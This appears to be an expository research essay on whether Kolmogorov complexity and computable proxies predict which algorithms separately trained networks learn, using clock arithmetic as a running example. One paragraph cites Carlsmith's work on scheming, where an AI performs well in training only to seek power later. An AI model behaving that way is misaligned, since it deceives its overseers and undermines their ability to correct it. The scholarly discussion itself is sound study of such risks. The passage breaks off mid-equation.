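# Do machine-independent complexity measures predict which algorithms separately trained neural networks learn?

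## What would it mean for complexity to predict what networks learn?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes an input (an image, a sentence, a pair of numbers) as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies its list by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear step, and the last layer produces the answer. The weights start out random. During training, a program feeds the network examples, measures the error in its answers and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, many thousands of times. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) list the ingredients as an architecture (the layout of the layers), a dataset, an error to minimise, and a learning rule with its random starting weights. They point out that none of these is hidden, and a researcher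 can record every weight at every step.

Even so, nobody can tell from the recipe what the trained network will be like inside. A run is one training of a network, with its own random starting weights and its own order of examples. It is also called a seed, after the number that starts the random generator. Separate runs of the same recipe end with different weights, which sometimes implement the same method of solving the task and sometimes different ones.

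A common explanation for the agreement is that training favours simple solutions. Most runs should then find the same solution when it is much simpler than the others, and scatter when several are about equally simple. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) describes a recurring theme of recent work, that the usual ways of building and training large networks produce a distribution over functions sharply skewed towards simple ones. In the most ambitious version of the idea, "simple" means having a short description in a sense that does not depend on any particular computer. The standard measure of that kind is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Testing the explanation first requires defining what two runs with "the same solution" have in common.

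### Function, algorithm and features

One example is addition modulo 12, the arithmetic of a clock face. It adds two numbers from 0 to 11 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 12, so 9 + 5 gives 2. There are 12 × 12 = 144 possible questions and at least three quite different ways to answer them.

| Algorithm | What it stores | How it gets 9 + 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a table | 144 answers | Row 9, column 5 holds a 2 |
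| Add, then subtract 12 if needed | Ordinary addition and the number 12 | 9 + 5 = 14, which is 12 or more, so 14 − 12 = 2 |
| Add two angles on a clock face | A step of 30° for each number | 270° + 150° = 420°, one full turn plus 60°, which is the position of 2 |

The three methods give the same answer to all 144 questions, so they compute the same function, but they are different algorithms because they use different steps.

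A network's internal features are a level below its algorithm. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature as a single number computed from the input, usually a weighted combination of the neurons in one layer. A network that adds angles can hold the cosine and sine of an angle as two features. It can then give each candidate answer c the score cos(30° × (a + b − c)), which is exactly 1 for the right answer and 0.87 for its neighbours. A step of 150° also works. With that step, 9 lands at 270° and 5 lands at 30°, and their sum is 300°, which is where 2 lands. (A step of 60° fails when used alone, since 2 and 8 land on the same spot.) Two runs could therefore both add angles, one in steps of 30° and the other in steps of 150°, and have uncorrelated features.

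This extends beyond clocks. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026) analysed two-layer linear networks exactly, where each layer only multiplies by a matrix. They found that two networks can compute the same function with different internal activity, or different functions with the same internal activity. A network with first layer W₁ and second layer W₂ computes the product W₂W₁. Replacing W₁ with MW₁ and W₂ with W₂M⁻¹, for any invertible matrix M, changes the activity between the layers but keeps the product the same. Changing only W₂ changes the function but keeps that activity the same. However, Braun and colleagues add that networks that keep working when noise disturbs their weights have much less of this freedom and have to use features suited to the task.

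Networks can also differ in their features while learning the same algorithm. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) deals with networks that process a sequence step by step while carrying an internal state. Changing the architecture of these networks can produce solutions with different internal activity but often the same underlying dynamics, meaning the pattern of states in which the network settles. A researcher who compared only the activity could therefore count the same solution twice.

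Even a claim that two methods agree in function must state which inputs it covers. If the three clock methods were given 20 + 20, the table would have no row for it, subtracting 12 once would give 28, which is wrong, and the angles would give 4, which is right. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, likewise notes that two trained models can agree closely on one set of inputs because those inputs are easy, yet disagree on out-of-distribution inputs, which are of a kind missing from the training data. The survey also concludes that scores for functional similarity and representational similarity (how alike the internal activations are) need not rise and fall together.

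### What a complexity score applies to

The 144 answers can be written as one long string. The table, the subtraction rule and the angles all produce the same string, so any complexity measure defined on functions gives all three the same score. Copying out the string takes about 516 bits, but a short program can generate it with far fewer. The existence of that program doesn't show that a network with this function uses the same algorithm, because a network that had memorised all 144 answers would get the same low score.

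A score on functions could still help predict how networks generalize. Suppose a network trains on only 100 of the 144 questions. There are 12⁴⁴ ways to answer the rest, all consistent with the training data. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) makes the general point that a function can fit the training inputs and still behave arbitrarily on unseen ones. If networks reliably fill the gaps with correct sums, something must favour that function over the others, and a preference for short descriptions is a serious candidate. But that preference would predict only the function, and gives no grounds for expecting networks to compute it using angles rather than subtraction.

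Predicting which algorithm a network learns requires a complexity measure on either programs or weights. The natural way to measure programs is to write each algorithm as code and count the bits. The table is long in any ordinary programming language, but which of the other two is shorter can depend on whether the language has addition or rotation built in. A measure on weights avoids the choice of programming language and scores the trained network itself, for instance by the total size of its weights. The architecture then determines which algorithms score as simple, and it's an open question whether those algorithms are also short as programs. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* calls narrow networks "not quite the same as short programs" but closely related to them, since a small network can directly encode a small logical circuit. A theorem about one kind of simplicity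 may therefore not apply to another.

### The universality hypothesis

The claim that separately trained networks end up alike predates attempts to explain it by simplicity. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers with the same architecture from four random starts. Their accuracies were nearly equal, between 58.65% and 58.84%, but this didn't show whether the networks had learned the same things. So Li and colleagues recorded each unit's responses to a large set of test images, and for each unit in one network they looked for the most strongly correlated unit in another.

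Some first-layer features appeared in both networks and others had no counterpart, with correlations ranging from near 1 for the best pairs to about 0.3 for the worst. The early layers matched better than the middle ones. Groups of units also tended to cover the same small subspace in different networks, even though the individual units within it differed.

Olah and colleagues turned the idea into a general claim in 2020: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." A circuit here is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. Their main examples, which they had seen in several image models, were units that detect curves and units that respond to fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other. They called the claim speculative and their evidence anecdotal. They also saw a weakness in the earlier correlation studies, because a detector for fur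 texture and a detector for dog bodies may respond to nearly the same photographs and still be different features. They thought better evidence would first establish what several features are, then show the same features in many models, and then show the same pattern of weights between them.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, distinguished two forms of the universality hypothesis. Strong universality holds that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality holds only that models' solutions share common principles, which each model implements in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. Their experiments on small algebraic tasks, including modular addition, supported the weak form and counted against the strong one. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, restated both forms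 as formal hypotheses and interpreted the evidence from such tasks the same way.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) draw a more useful distinction in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Weak universality is convergence in algorithms or recurring patterns of computation, even where the internal encodings differ, and strong universality is convergence of the internal representations. In the clock example, weak universality would hold if every run added angles, while strong universality would also require every run to use the same steps. Barez and colleagues judge the weak form supported and the strong form less so, partly because the similarity scores used to support the strong form have proved fragile.

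The sharper wording matters because the older weak form is hard to refute. Almost any two solutions share "common principles" if they are described abstractly enough. For example, a look-up table and a pair of angles both turn two numbers into a third. A claim of convergence is therefore meaningful only if researchers fix the level of description in advance.

Much research strategy depends on the answer. Olah and colleagues write that if universality holds in its strongest form, researchers could compile a catalogue of features once, like a periodic table, and look for those features in every model. If universality is mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a handful of socially important models "and hope they stop changing every year". Chughtai and colleagues say that lessons from small networks carry over to the models people use only if universality holds. Barez and colleagues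 warn that if only weak universality holds, even a complete understanding of one model might fail to generalise to others.

### What a fair test requires

Convergence alone is poor evidence that networks favor simple solutions. The 2025 work on recurrent networks cites a simplicity bias to explain cases where different networks trained on one task reach effectively the same minimal solution. But runs that share an architecture and a dataset could agree for many other reasons. Simon and colleagues point to recent evidence that similar representations may ultimately come from structure in the data. A test has to be designed to separate these explanations.

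The experimenter needs a list of candidate algorithms and a reliable way to tell which one a network has learned. Accuracy can't distinguish them if they all solve the task perfectly, and correlation can pick out features that the network doesn't use. Intervention is a better test. If a network adds angles, then deleting the parts that carry the angles should ruin its answers, and deleting everything else should leave them intact. Chughtai and colleagues ran checks of this kind on their networks.

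The complexity scores must be independent of the training outcomes they are meant to predict. *Cognitive Thermometers* (2026), which studies the meanings of words such as quantifiers ("all", "most"), observes that every symbolic measure of simplicity depends on an arbitrary choice of language. It proposes ease of learning as a better measure, because largely the same meanings are easier to learn for LSTMs and transformers, two very different types of network. One could fairly use ease of learning in one type of network to predict results in another. But saying that networks learn what is easy for networks to learn explains nothing, and adjusting a measure after seeing which solutions the networks learned is circular in the same way.

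The test also needs many runs, because the prediction is about frequencies. If a solution turns up in one run out of ten, the chance that it never appears is about two in three with four runs, the number Li and colleagues had, and about one in two hundred with fifty. More runs also make it possible to test sharper predictions than a vague preference for simplicity, which would be compatible with almost any split. One common way to turn complexity into probability is to halve a solution's chance for each extra bit of description. Two candidates that differ by three bits should then appear in a ratio of eight to one, or about 44 runs to 6 in a set of fifty where they are the only candidates.

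Finally, a test of the measure has to compare it with other predictors on the same runs. The obvious ones are the total size of the weights, how quickly training finds a solution, and the share of all possible weight settings that produce that solution. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* treats this share, called the volume, as a consequence of simplicity bias and not as a separate explanation. If that is right, volume and simplicity will mostly make the same predictions, and the informative experiments will be those where their predictions differ.

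Chughtai and colleagues came close to such a test. They had a mathematically complete list of candidate features, guessed in advance that features of lower dimension would count as simpler, and counted which features 50 runs learned on one task. The guess was only partly right. They then observed that the more complex features might perform better for the same total weight, which left it unclear which features were simplest for a network. They may well be right, but if this observation is used to redefine complexity after the prediction failed, the new definition has to be tested on new runs.

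A complexity measure would fail most clearly if networks learned a solution with a clearly worse score in most runs. It would also count against the measure if two solutions had equal scores but networks consistently learned one more often, because something other than complexity must determine which one they learn. If switching to an equally reasonable programming language reversed the predicted order, that would undermine a measure that claims to be machine-independent. A measure that passed all of these tests could still be redundant if the size of the weights predicted the same runs just as well.

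## Does Kolmogorov complexity depend on the choice of machine?

Kolmogorov complexity, written K, scores a string of symbols by the length in bits of its shortest program. Different computers have different instructions, so the length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. The definition therefore fixes one universal machine U, a computer that can run any program written for any other computer once it has a suitable interpreter. Then

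K_U(x) = the length of the shortest program that makes U print x.

On any ordinary machine, a string of a million zeros has a low K, because the program needs only the symbol, the count and an instruction to repeat. A sequence of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a K close to a million. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ programs shorter than n − c bits, so fewer than one string in 2ᶜ has a program more than c bits shorter than the string itself.

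### The invariance theorem

K is considered machine-independent because of the invariance theorem, which limits how much its value can differ between two universal machines. The proof takes a few lines.

1. Take two universal machines, U and V, and any string x. Let q be the shortest program for x on V, so that q has K_V(x) bits.
2. Since U is universal, it has an interpreter for V. This is a fixed string that, when placed in front of any program for V, makes U print what V would have printed. Call its length c_UV.
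3. The interpreter followed by q is then a program for x on U, and its length is c_UV + K_V(x).
4. The shortest program for x on U cannot be longer than this one, so K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c_UV.
5. Swapping the two machines gives K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + c_VU, where c_VU is the length of an interpreter for U on V.

The two values of K therefore differ by at most the length of the longer interpreter. Neither interpreter depends on x, so the same limit holds for every string.

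No program can compute K for every string. Suppose a million-bit program could. A programmer could add a short loop that goes through all strings in order, computes K for each, and prints the first one with a K of at least two million. The result would be barely longer than a million bits, yet it would print a string that no program under two million bits can print. Upper bounds are easy to get, because any program that prints x shows that K is no larger than that program's length, and compression routines such as Lempel-Ziv give similar estimates. But there is no general way to rule out a shorter program, because some of the shorter candidates will still be running and no procedure can always tell whether a program will ever stop.

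### When the constant decides the order

Suppose solution A takes 100 bits on U and solution B takes 140, so A is simpler on U. A second machine, V, reads the first bit of its program. If that bit is 0, V prints B. If it is 1, V runs the remaining bits as a program for U. V is universal because it can run any program for U with one extra bit added to the front.

| | K on machine U | K on machine V |
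|---|---|---|
| Solution A | 100 bits | 101 bits |
| Solution B | 140 bits | 1 bit |

V reverses the order without violating the theorem. An interpreter for V on U has to contain the 140-bit program for B and instructions for reading the first bit, so it might be 300 bits long. The theorem then requires only that 140 ≤ 1 + 300.

The same inequalities imply that if B's shortest program is g bits longer than A's on U, it is at least g − (c_UV + c_VU) bits longer on V. The order is therefore guaranteed to stay the same only if g exceeds the combined length of the two interpreters. That length is 301 bits here, so a gap of 40 bits is far too small.

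There is no limit to how much a string's complexity can differ between machines. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller modifies a normal computer so that the one-bit program 0 outputs a particular string of a million coin tosses. This lowers the string's complexity from about a million bits to one. The modified computer is plainly unnatural, but the theory treats all universal computers as equal, so it gives no grounds for rejecting this one.

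The algorithms that researchers look for in small networks are short enough for the choice of machine to matter. In Python, the rule for clock addition is `(a+b)%12`, which is eight characters, or 64 bits. An interpreter for a full programming language is usually far longer than that, and longer than the 516-bit look-up table.

On a clock with 1,000 hours, the table has a million entries and takes about ten million bits, while the subtraction rule grows only by the digits of the new number. Given any two machines, a large enough clock makes the rule shorter than the table on both. But the method that adds angles also stays short as the clock grows. The difference in code length between subtracting and adding angles stays roughly the same, so the theorem can't rank these two methods however large the clock is.

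### The universal prior

To turn lengths into probabilities, feed U with coin tosses in place of a program. The chance that the tosses spell out a particular program of n bits is 2⁻ⁿ. The probability that U prints x is the sum of these chances over all programs that print x:

P_U(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), over all programs p for which U prints x.

The programs must be self-delimiting, meaning that no program is the beginning of another, which keeps the total from exceeding 1. Ray Solomonoff proposed this distribution, called the universal prior, in the 1960s. The shortest program contributes most, and −log₂ P_U(x) equals K_U(x) up to a constant. The rule that each extra bit halves a solution's chance comes from this relationship.

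The constant matters more here than it did for K, because a difference of c bits in length becomes a factor of 2ᶜ in probability. On machine U, solution A is roughly 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) times as probable as B, while on machine V, B is roughly 2¹⁰⁰ times as probable as A. If training really drew solutions from the universal prior, practically every run would find A if the prior were defined using U, and B if it were defined using V.

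Solomonoff wanted to use the prior for prediction. His method, Solomonoff induction, initially gives shorter programs more weight, then reduces the weight of programs that predict the data badly. It predicts the next symbol using a mixture of the programs' predictions, averaged by weight. If a program starts with weight w, the mixture's total loss, measured in bits, never exceeds that program's loss by more than log₂(1/w). For a starting weight of 2⁻³⁰⁰, the excess is at most 300 bits, however long the data sequence is.

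Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, points out that this argument doesn't depend on simplicity. It requires only that every predictor on the list start with some positive weight. He adds that replacing the fair coins with other computable random sources, such as biased coins, gives the same family of priors, but short programs then no longer correspond neatly to high probability. The success of Solomonoff induction therefore gives no reason to think that short programs are special. This is a strong point, and defenders of an objective simplicity need another argument to answer it.

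### The search for a natural machine

One could object that nobody would use machine V, because a sensible person would pick a small, ordinary language with no long strings hidden in it. One way to make this precise is to require that any candidate machine and some fixed reference machine each have a short interpreter on the other. V fails this test if 300 bits counts as long.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, object that this only moves the choice to the reference machine. Their examples also show that switching machines can do a lot of harm even when the interpreter is short. They study AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs all computable environments by a universal prior and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. They construct a prior that puts great weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows a fixed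 policy, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from that policy. The agent then never departs, provided that the policy's expected reward is above a small amount ε. For ε = 1/1000, the machine that defines this prior can simulate the normal machine with an interpreter of only about ten bits. The interpreter in the other direction has to describe the policy, so it is also short if the policy is simple, such as "do nothing".

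These results concern agents, and Leike and Hutter stress that K and Solomonoff induction do have invariance theorems. Unlike a predictor, AIXI chooses its own data. A predictor with a bad prior keeps receiving evidence against it, but the agent that wrongly expects an action to be harmful never takes that action, so it never sees the evidence that would correct it. A network trained on a fixed dataset is closer to the predictor because it doesn't choose its data.

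Müller tried to remove the choice of machine by ranking machines according to how easily other machines can imitate them. An unnatural machine is hard to imitate, because any interpreter for it has to include its built-in oddities. He therefore defined a random walk over all universal machines. Feeding one random bit to a machine leaves a machine that takes the rest of the program as input, and this is the next machine on the walk. If the walk settled into stable long-run frequencies, natural machines would come up often and unnatural ones rarely. Averaging over all machines, weighted by those frequencies, would then give a K that didn't depend on any particular machine.

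The walk doesn't settle into stable frequencies over the set of all universal machines. Müller constructs an infinite chain of universal machines M₁, M₂, M₃, and so on, in which Mᵢ reads i bits, returns to an ordinary machine if they are all zeros, and otherwise turns into Mᵢ₊₁. The chance of leaving the chain is 1/2 at M₁, 1/4 at M₂ and 1/8 at M₃, and it shrinks so fast that a walk starting at M₁ has about a 29% chance of never leaving. Stable frequencies do exist for some restricted sets of machines, but someone has to choose the set.

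Müller also argues, more generally, that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine will face the same ambiguity. Strings are names for things, and any computable reshuffling of the names produces an equally good set of machines that assign different complexities to the strings.

If a neural network receives each number on the clock through its own input unit and has one output unit per answer, it has no information about the order of the numbers. Shuffling the labels 0 to 11 therefore gives it a task of the same difficulty. The shuffled table can have a much higher K, though, because recording an arbitrary order of twelve symbols takes about 29 bits. A universal prior on an ordinary machine could make the shuffled table some 500 million times less probable, while untrained networks with symmetric random weights produce both tables equally often. Ignoring the labels when measuring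 complexity would remove this mismatch, but that amounts to choosing a machine to suit the network.

The small-language reply is still useful in practice. A researcher could choose several compact languages before the experiment and trust only the rankings that are the same in all of them. Such agreement would show that the result does not depend on one quirky instruction set, but it would cover only languages that people happened to design, which is a much weaker guarantee than the invariance theorem seemed to provide.

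### Comparisons in the limit

Another reply is that the constant matters less as the data grow. A 300-bit interpreter adds 0.3 bits per symbol to the description of a thousand symbols, but only 0.0003 to the description of a million. For any two machines, the difference in complexity per symbol approaches zero as the string gets longer.

According to Sterkenburg, the answer depends on whether the machines are chosen before the string. For any two fixed machines, the difference per symbol between their values of K goes to zero as the string grows. But if the string is fixed before the machines are chosen, the total difference between their values of K "can be literally anything". Research on which algorithm a network learns nearly always falls under the second case because the task is fixed, as in clock addition, which has 144 answers.

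Finite data cause the same problem for prediction. On a computable sequence, Solomonoff induction makes at most a constant multiple of the sequence's K in mistakes. Leike and Hutter note that if the sequence's shortest program on the chosen machine is longer than m bits, this bound does not guarantee fewer than m mistakes in the first m predictions. For example, a bound of 300 mistakes is useless for a sequence of 200 bits.

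*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) describes a further difficulty. Defenders of Solomonoff induction answer the objection that it depends on the choice of machine by appealing to convergence in the limit. To the objection that K is uncomputable, they reply that it can be approximated computably. Neth argues that they cannot give both answers, because no computable approximation behaves in the limit as the universal prior does.

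An argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam shows that every computable predictor fails to learn some computable sequence. Given any such predictor, we can generate a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, but the predictor never learns it, although a universal prior does. Two computable approximations to a universal prior that start from different machines can therefore disagree forever. A neural network is also a computable method, so the convergence results for the ideal prior do not carry over to it.

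Sterkenburg goes further, arguing that any preference can count as a preference for simplicity in some language, because any probability distribution corresponds to a code that gives probable objects short names. Any computable predictor also approximates Solomonoff induction on some universal machine. Describing a neural network as such an approximation therefore rules nothing out until someone specifies the machine. He makes this criticism of Mingard and colleagues (2025), who compared the functions of random networks with the universal prior. He objects to treating one compression routine as a stand-in for simplicity in general, but he doesn't dispute their measurements, which he calls interesting and possibly significant.

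### Accessibility in place of simplicity

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland accept much of this, and Hutter also worked with Leike on bad priors. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, they call simplicity "a catch-all term for any possible preference we have". They keep the universal prior but drop the claim that it measures anything absolute.

They start from a No Free Lunch theorem, which extends the earlier count of ways to answer the unseen clock questions to any task. With k possible outputs and m of n inputs seen, kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit the data, and at any unseen input each output occurs in the same number of them. A learner that treats all functions as equally likely therefore does no better than chance on new inputs, however much data it has. To do better, it needs a preference for some functions over others, which has to come from outside the data. Earlier tasks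 can't supply this preference, because predicting the next task from earlier ones is a problem of the same form.

Their example uses the numbers 0 to 18 with arithmetic modulo 19. A function sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. There are 19¹⁶ functions that fit, about 288 quintillion, and equal numbers of them give each possible value at 0. Most people would guess f(x) = x, which gives 0 at 0. But the cubic

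g(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) = x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 (mod 19)

fits the three observations equally well, because the product vanishes at 4, 8 and 11, and it gives 9 at 0.

Ebtekar and colleagues argue that counting functions doesn't justify preferring the straight line to the cubic. A statistician might prefer the line because there are only 361 functions of the form ax + b, against 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less, so a line that fits three points is less likely to do so by luck. But the cubic also belongs to a family of 361, the functions x³ − 4x² + ax + b. Although this family looks contrived, the mathematics of small families gives no reason to consider it worse than the family of lines. A rule favouring low degree doesn't settle the matter, because it does badly on other functions that people find simple, such as rounding down to a multiple of ten.

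On their account, the two functions differ in how easily a learner could have reached them. We can easily write a program that settles on f(x) = x after the first observation. We could not plausibly write one that settles on this particular cubic before seeing all three, unless we had already put the equivalent of the observations 4, 8 and 11 into the code. Specifying which three of the nineteen inputs are special takes about ten bits.

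They define accessibility relative to an information vantage point, which is a universal machine U and a store of data q that its programs can consult. The text of *Hamlet* is long when written out, shorter when compressed, and shorter still as a command that downloads it. For somebody who knows the play by heart, the words "Text of Hamlet" are enough. If a more suitable computer than U is available, q can include an interpreter for it, which programs can call with a short instruction.

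The main theorem of the paper says what this buys. Let M^q(x) be the probability that a random program with access to q produces data beginning with x. Let a rival predictor have code p, and let μ_p(x) be the probability it gives to the same data. The total losses of the two predictors are log 1/M^q(x) and log 1/μ_p(x), so the rival's advantage is log μ_p(x)/M^q(x). A random program that can consult p has a fixed chance of imitating the rival, which means that μ_p(x) is at most a constant times M^p(x). Giving the programs access to q as well cannot lower the probability of x by more than a constant factor. It follows that, up to an additive constant,

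advantage of the rival ≤ log M^(p,q)(x) − log M^q(x).

The right-hand side is how many bits shorter the description of the data becomes when someone who already has q also gets the rival's code. A rival can win by a wide margin only if its code already contains information about the data that the vantage point lacks.

This is a good answer to why anyone should prefer f(x) = x, but it helps less with predicting what networks learn. The theorem still has an additive constant that depends on U, though Ebtekar and colleagues say one can keep it small by choosing U well. It also compares total losses without ranking the algorithms that produce them. The main difficulty is that somebody has to specify q for a network that has not yet seen any data. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that common computing primitives might inform q, but somebody then has to decide whether addition or rotation is a primitive,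 so the problem of choosing a machine becomes the problem of choosing q.

### Blum's axioms

"Machine-independent" has a second meaning in computer science that is easy to confuse with the first. In 1967 Manuel Blum published an axiomatic theory of the resources that programs use while they run, such as time and memory. The theory places only two conditions on a measure of resource use.

- The measure has a value for a given program and input exactly when the program halts on that input.
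- A procedure exists that can always decide whether a given program uses exactly m units on a given input.

Running time satisfies both conditions, because we can run the program for m steps and check whether it halts on the last one. Memory use does too, if it is left undefined when the program never halts. A program confined to m memory cells has finitely many possible states, so it must eventually halt, need more memory or repeat a state. Program length fails the first condition, since a program that runs forever still has a length. K is not a measure of this kind either, and no procedure can always decide whether K(x) = m.

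The theorems in Blum's theory are independent of the machine because they hold for every measure that meets his two conditions. His speed-up theorem, for example, implies that some functions have no fastest program, because for every program that computes them, another is exponentially faster on all but finitely many inputs. The complexity values still depend on the machine, since a new instruction can make a slow task take a single step, just as it can make a long program short. Any two of Blum's measures bound each other through some computable function, on all but finitely many inputs for each program, but that function can grow enormously fast. The invariance theorem for K is far tighter, because it limits the difference between machines to an additive constant.

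Running time matters for neural networks, but K measures only a program's length. A short program can take a billion steps to finish. A network with a fixed number of layers does the same amount of computation on every input, so it cannot carry out such a program step by step, however short the code. By contrast, the look-up table for the clock is long to write down but finishes in one step. Ebtekar and colleagues set no limit on computing time in their theory and leave time-limited versions of accessibility to future work.

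## Which complexity measures can be computed for a neural network?

No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity (K), so researchers score real networks with substitutes: Lempel-Ziv complexity, circuit size, description length, block decomposition, weight norm and the local learning coefficient. Some of these require only a network's outputs and others require its weights, so they can easily rank two solutions differently by simplicity.

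Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, similarly distinguishes between an algorithm that is short when rewritten as code and one that is simple in the network's own parameters. He asks whether advanced AIs might perform well in training only as a way to gain power later. One argument for expecting this is that training selects for simplicity and the goals of such AIs can be simple, in one of these two senses. Carlsmith gives the simplicity arguments little independent weight.

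### Lempel-Ziv complexity

A function with four binary inputs has 16 possible input combinations. If we list them in counting order, from 0000 to 1111, the outputs form a 16-bit string, the function's truth table. To compute Lempel-Ziv complexity, we cut this string into phrases from left to right. A phrase continues as long as it copies a sequence that began earlier in the string, and ends with the first symbol that breaks the copy.

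| Function | Truth table, cut into phrases | Phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last input | 0 · 1 · 01010101010101 | 3 |
| No evident rule | 0 · 1 · 00 · 11 · 101 · 000 · 1011 | 7 |
| Parity: 1 if the number of 1s is odd | 0 · 1 · 10 · 100 · 1100 · 1011 · 0 | 7 |

In the top row, every symbol after the first two copies the one two places earlier, so one long phrase covers them all. A common way to convert the phrase count to bits is to average the counts from reading the string forwards and backwards, then multiply by the logarithm of its length (here, log₂ 16 = 4). This gives 12 bits for the regular table, 26 for the irregular one (which has six phrases when read backwards) and 28 for parity. Any of these tables can be written out in 16 bits, so the figures are useful only for ranking.

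The ranking isn't very good either. Parity is addition modulo 2, the same kind of arithmetic as on the clock, and a very short program can compute it. But its pattern doesn't consist of repeated phrases, so it gets a higher complexity score than a table with no evident rule.

The score also depends on the order in which the inputs are listed. All three tables contain eight 0s and eight 1s, so reordering the inputs could turn any of them into any other. Even a small change in order can alter the score. The table for copying the second input bit, 0000111100001111, has four phrases, while the table for copying the last bit has three, although the two tasks would be equally hard for a network that treats its input bits alike.

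Like any measure that depends only on the function a network computes, this measure can't distinguish two algorithms that give the same outputs for the same inputs. For larger networks, researchers have to choose a sample of inputs as well as the order in which to list them, because nobody can list every possible image or sentence.

### Circuit size

A Boolean circuit computes a function with simple gates such as AND, OR and NOT. The circuit size of a function is the number of gates in the smallest circuit that computes it. A formula is a circuit in which each gate feeds only one other gate, so it has to recompute any intermediate result it uses more than once.

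Parity is simpler when measured by circuit size. An exclusive-or gate outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, and three of them compute the parity of four inputs. With only AND, OR and NOT gates, each exclusive-or takes four gates, so the circuit needs 12. Repeating the last input takes no gates in either case. Circuit size therefore depends on the choice of gates, as K depends on the choice of machine, but changing the gates changes circuit size by at most a constant factor, because a small circuit of one kind can replace each gate of the other. For ordinary gates the factor is small.

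The smallest circuit that computes a function is hard to find. There are 65,536 functions of four binary inputs, so a computer can search them all. With eight inputs there are about 10⁷⁷, and nobody knows an efficient general method for finding the smallest circuit. Any circuit we find that computes the function gives an upper bound on the smallest size, just as any program gives an upper bound on K.

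Unlike K, circuit size reflects how much computation a function needs, because a circuit must have a gate for every step. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse (2023) expects fully connected networks to favour functions with low Boolean circuit complexity, or something very close to it, but says this should be verified. Researchers can also count the gates in a particular circuit, which measures the complexity of an algorithm and not only of a function.

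### Description length

Description length starts from a simple game. A sender wants to transmit some data to a receiver, and may first send a model that predicts the data. An answer to which the model gives probability p then costs log₂(1/p) bits, so good predictions make the data cheap. The total is

length of the model + Σ log₂(1/p), over all answers in the data.

For addition on the 12-hour clock, each of the 144 answers takes log₂ 12 ≈ 3.58 bits to send without a model, so the whole look-up table takes 516 bits. With a network that gives every correct answer a probability of 99%, the answers take about 2 bits in total. Sending the network therefore saves bits only if its weights take fewer than about 514 bits, and a thousand weights exceed that even at one bit each. On a 1,000-hour clock, the table takes about ten million bits. A network of 100,000 weights stored at eight bits each takes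 800,000 bits, and encoding the answers with its 99% predictions adds about 14,500, so the total is far smaller than the table.

If we count only the weights and not the data, the best network is one whose weights are all zero, which is useless. Counting the errors as well rules out this network. But when all the candidates fit the data perfectly, the errors add the same amount to each total, so only the weights affect the ranking. The ranking then depends on whether we store the weights at full precision, round them, or delete the unimportant ones, and two reasonable codes can rank the same two networks differently.

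### Block-decomposition estimates of K

Block decomposition tries to estimate K itself. Researchers run huge numbers of small Turing machines, which are simple theoretical computers with a few internal states, and record how often each small block of bits comes out. Under the universal prior, a block with a short program should come out often, so minus the logarithm of its frequency is an estimate of its K. For a larger object, they cut it into blocks and compute

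estimate = Σ (estimated K of the block + log₂ of its number of copies), over all distinct blocks.

A matrix made of 64 copies of one block therefore costs the estimate for that block plus six bits.

The available tables cover only binary blocks, of at most 4 × 4 bits in the two-dimensional case. A 16-bit truth table fits into one block, but a network has many weights, and they aren't binary. One workaround is to keep only the sign of each weight, which discards its size. In *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis*, Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues (2026) keep more information about size. They round each weight to a whole number with a fixed number of bits, then split the numbers into layers, one for each bit position. A weight stored as 13 (1101 in binary) puts 1, 1, 0 and 1 in successive layers, starting from the top. They estimate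 the complexity of each layer separately and add the results. They compared trained weights with random ones in 100 pretrained models of up to 100 million parameters, and report that complexity falls as models learn, mostly in the top layers.

Older measures, such as the curvature of the loss, can change while the network's function stays the same, which is part of the motivation for this approach. But a score on the weights has the same problem. Swapping two hidden neurons along with their connections doesn't change the function, but it rearranges the rows and columns of the weight matrices and so changes the blocks. The method also misses any pattern larger than a block unless that pattern produces repeated blocks. The score still depends on a choice of machine, because the frequencies come from Turing machines in one particular format.

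### Weight norm

The weight norm is much easier to compute. The usual version is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Weight decay, a standard part of training, pushes this number down at every step.

Its weakness shows up in networks that use ReLU, a step that passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, write out the symmetry for two layers with weights W₁ and W₂ and constants b₁ and b₂. For any positive number α,

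W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = αW₂ ReLU(W₁x/α + b₁/α) + b₂.

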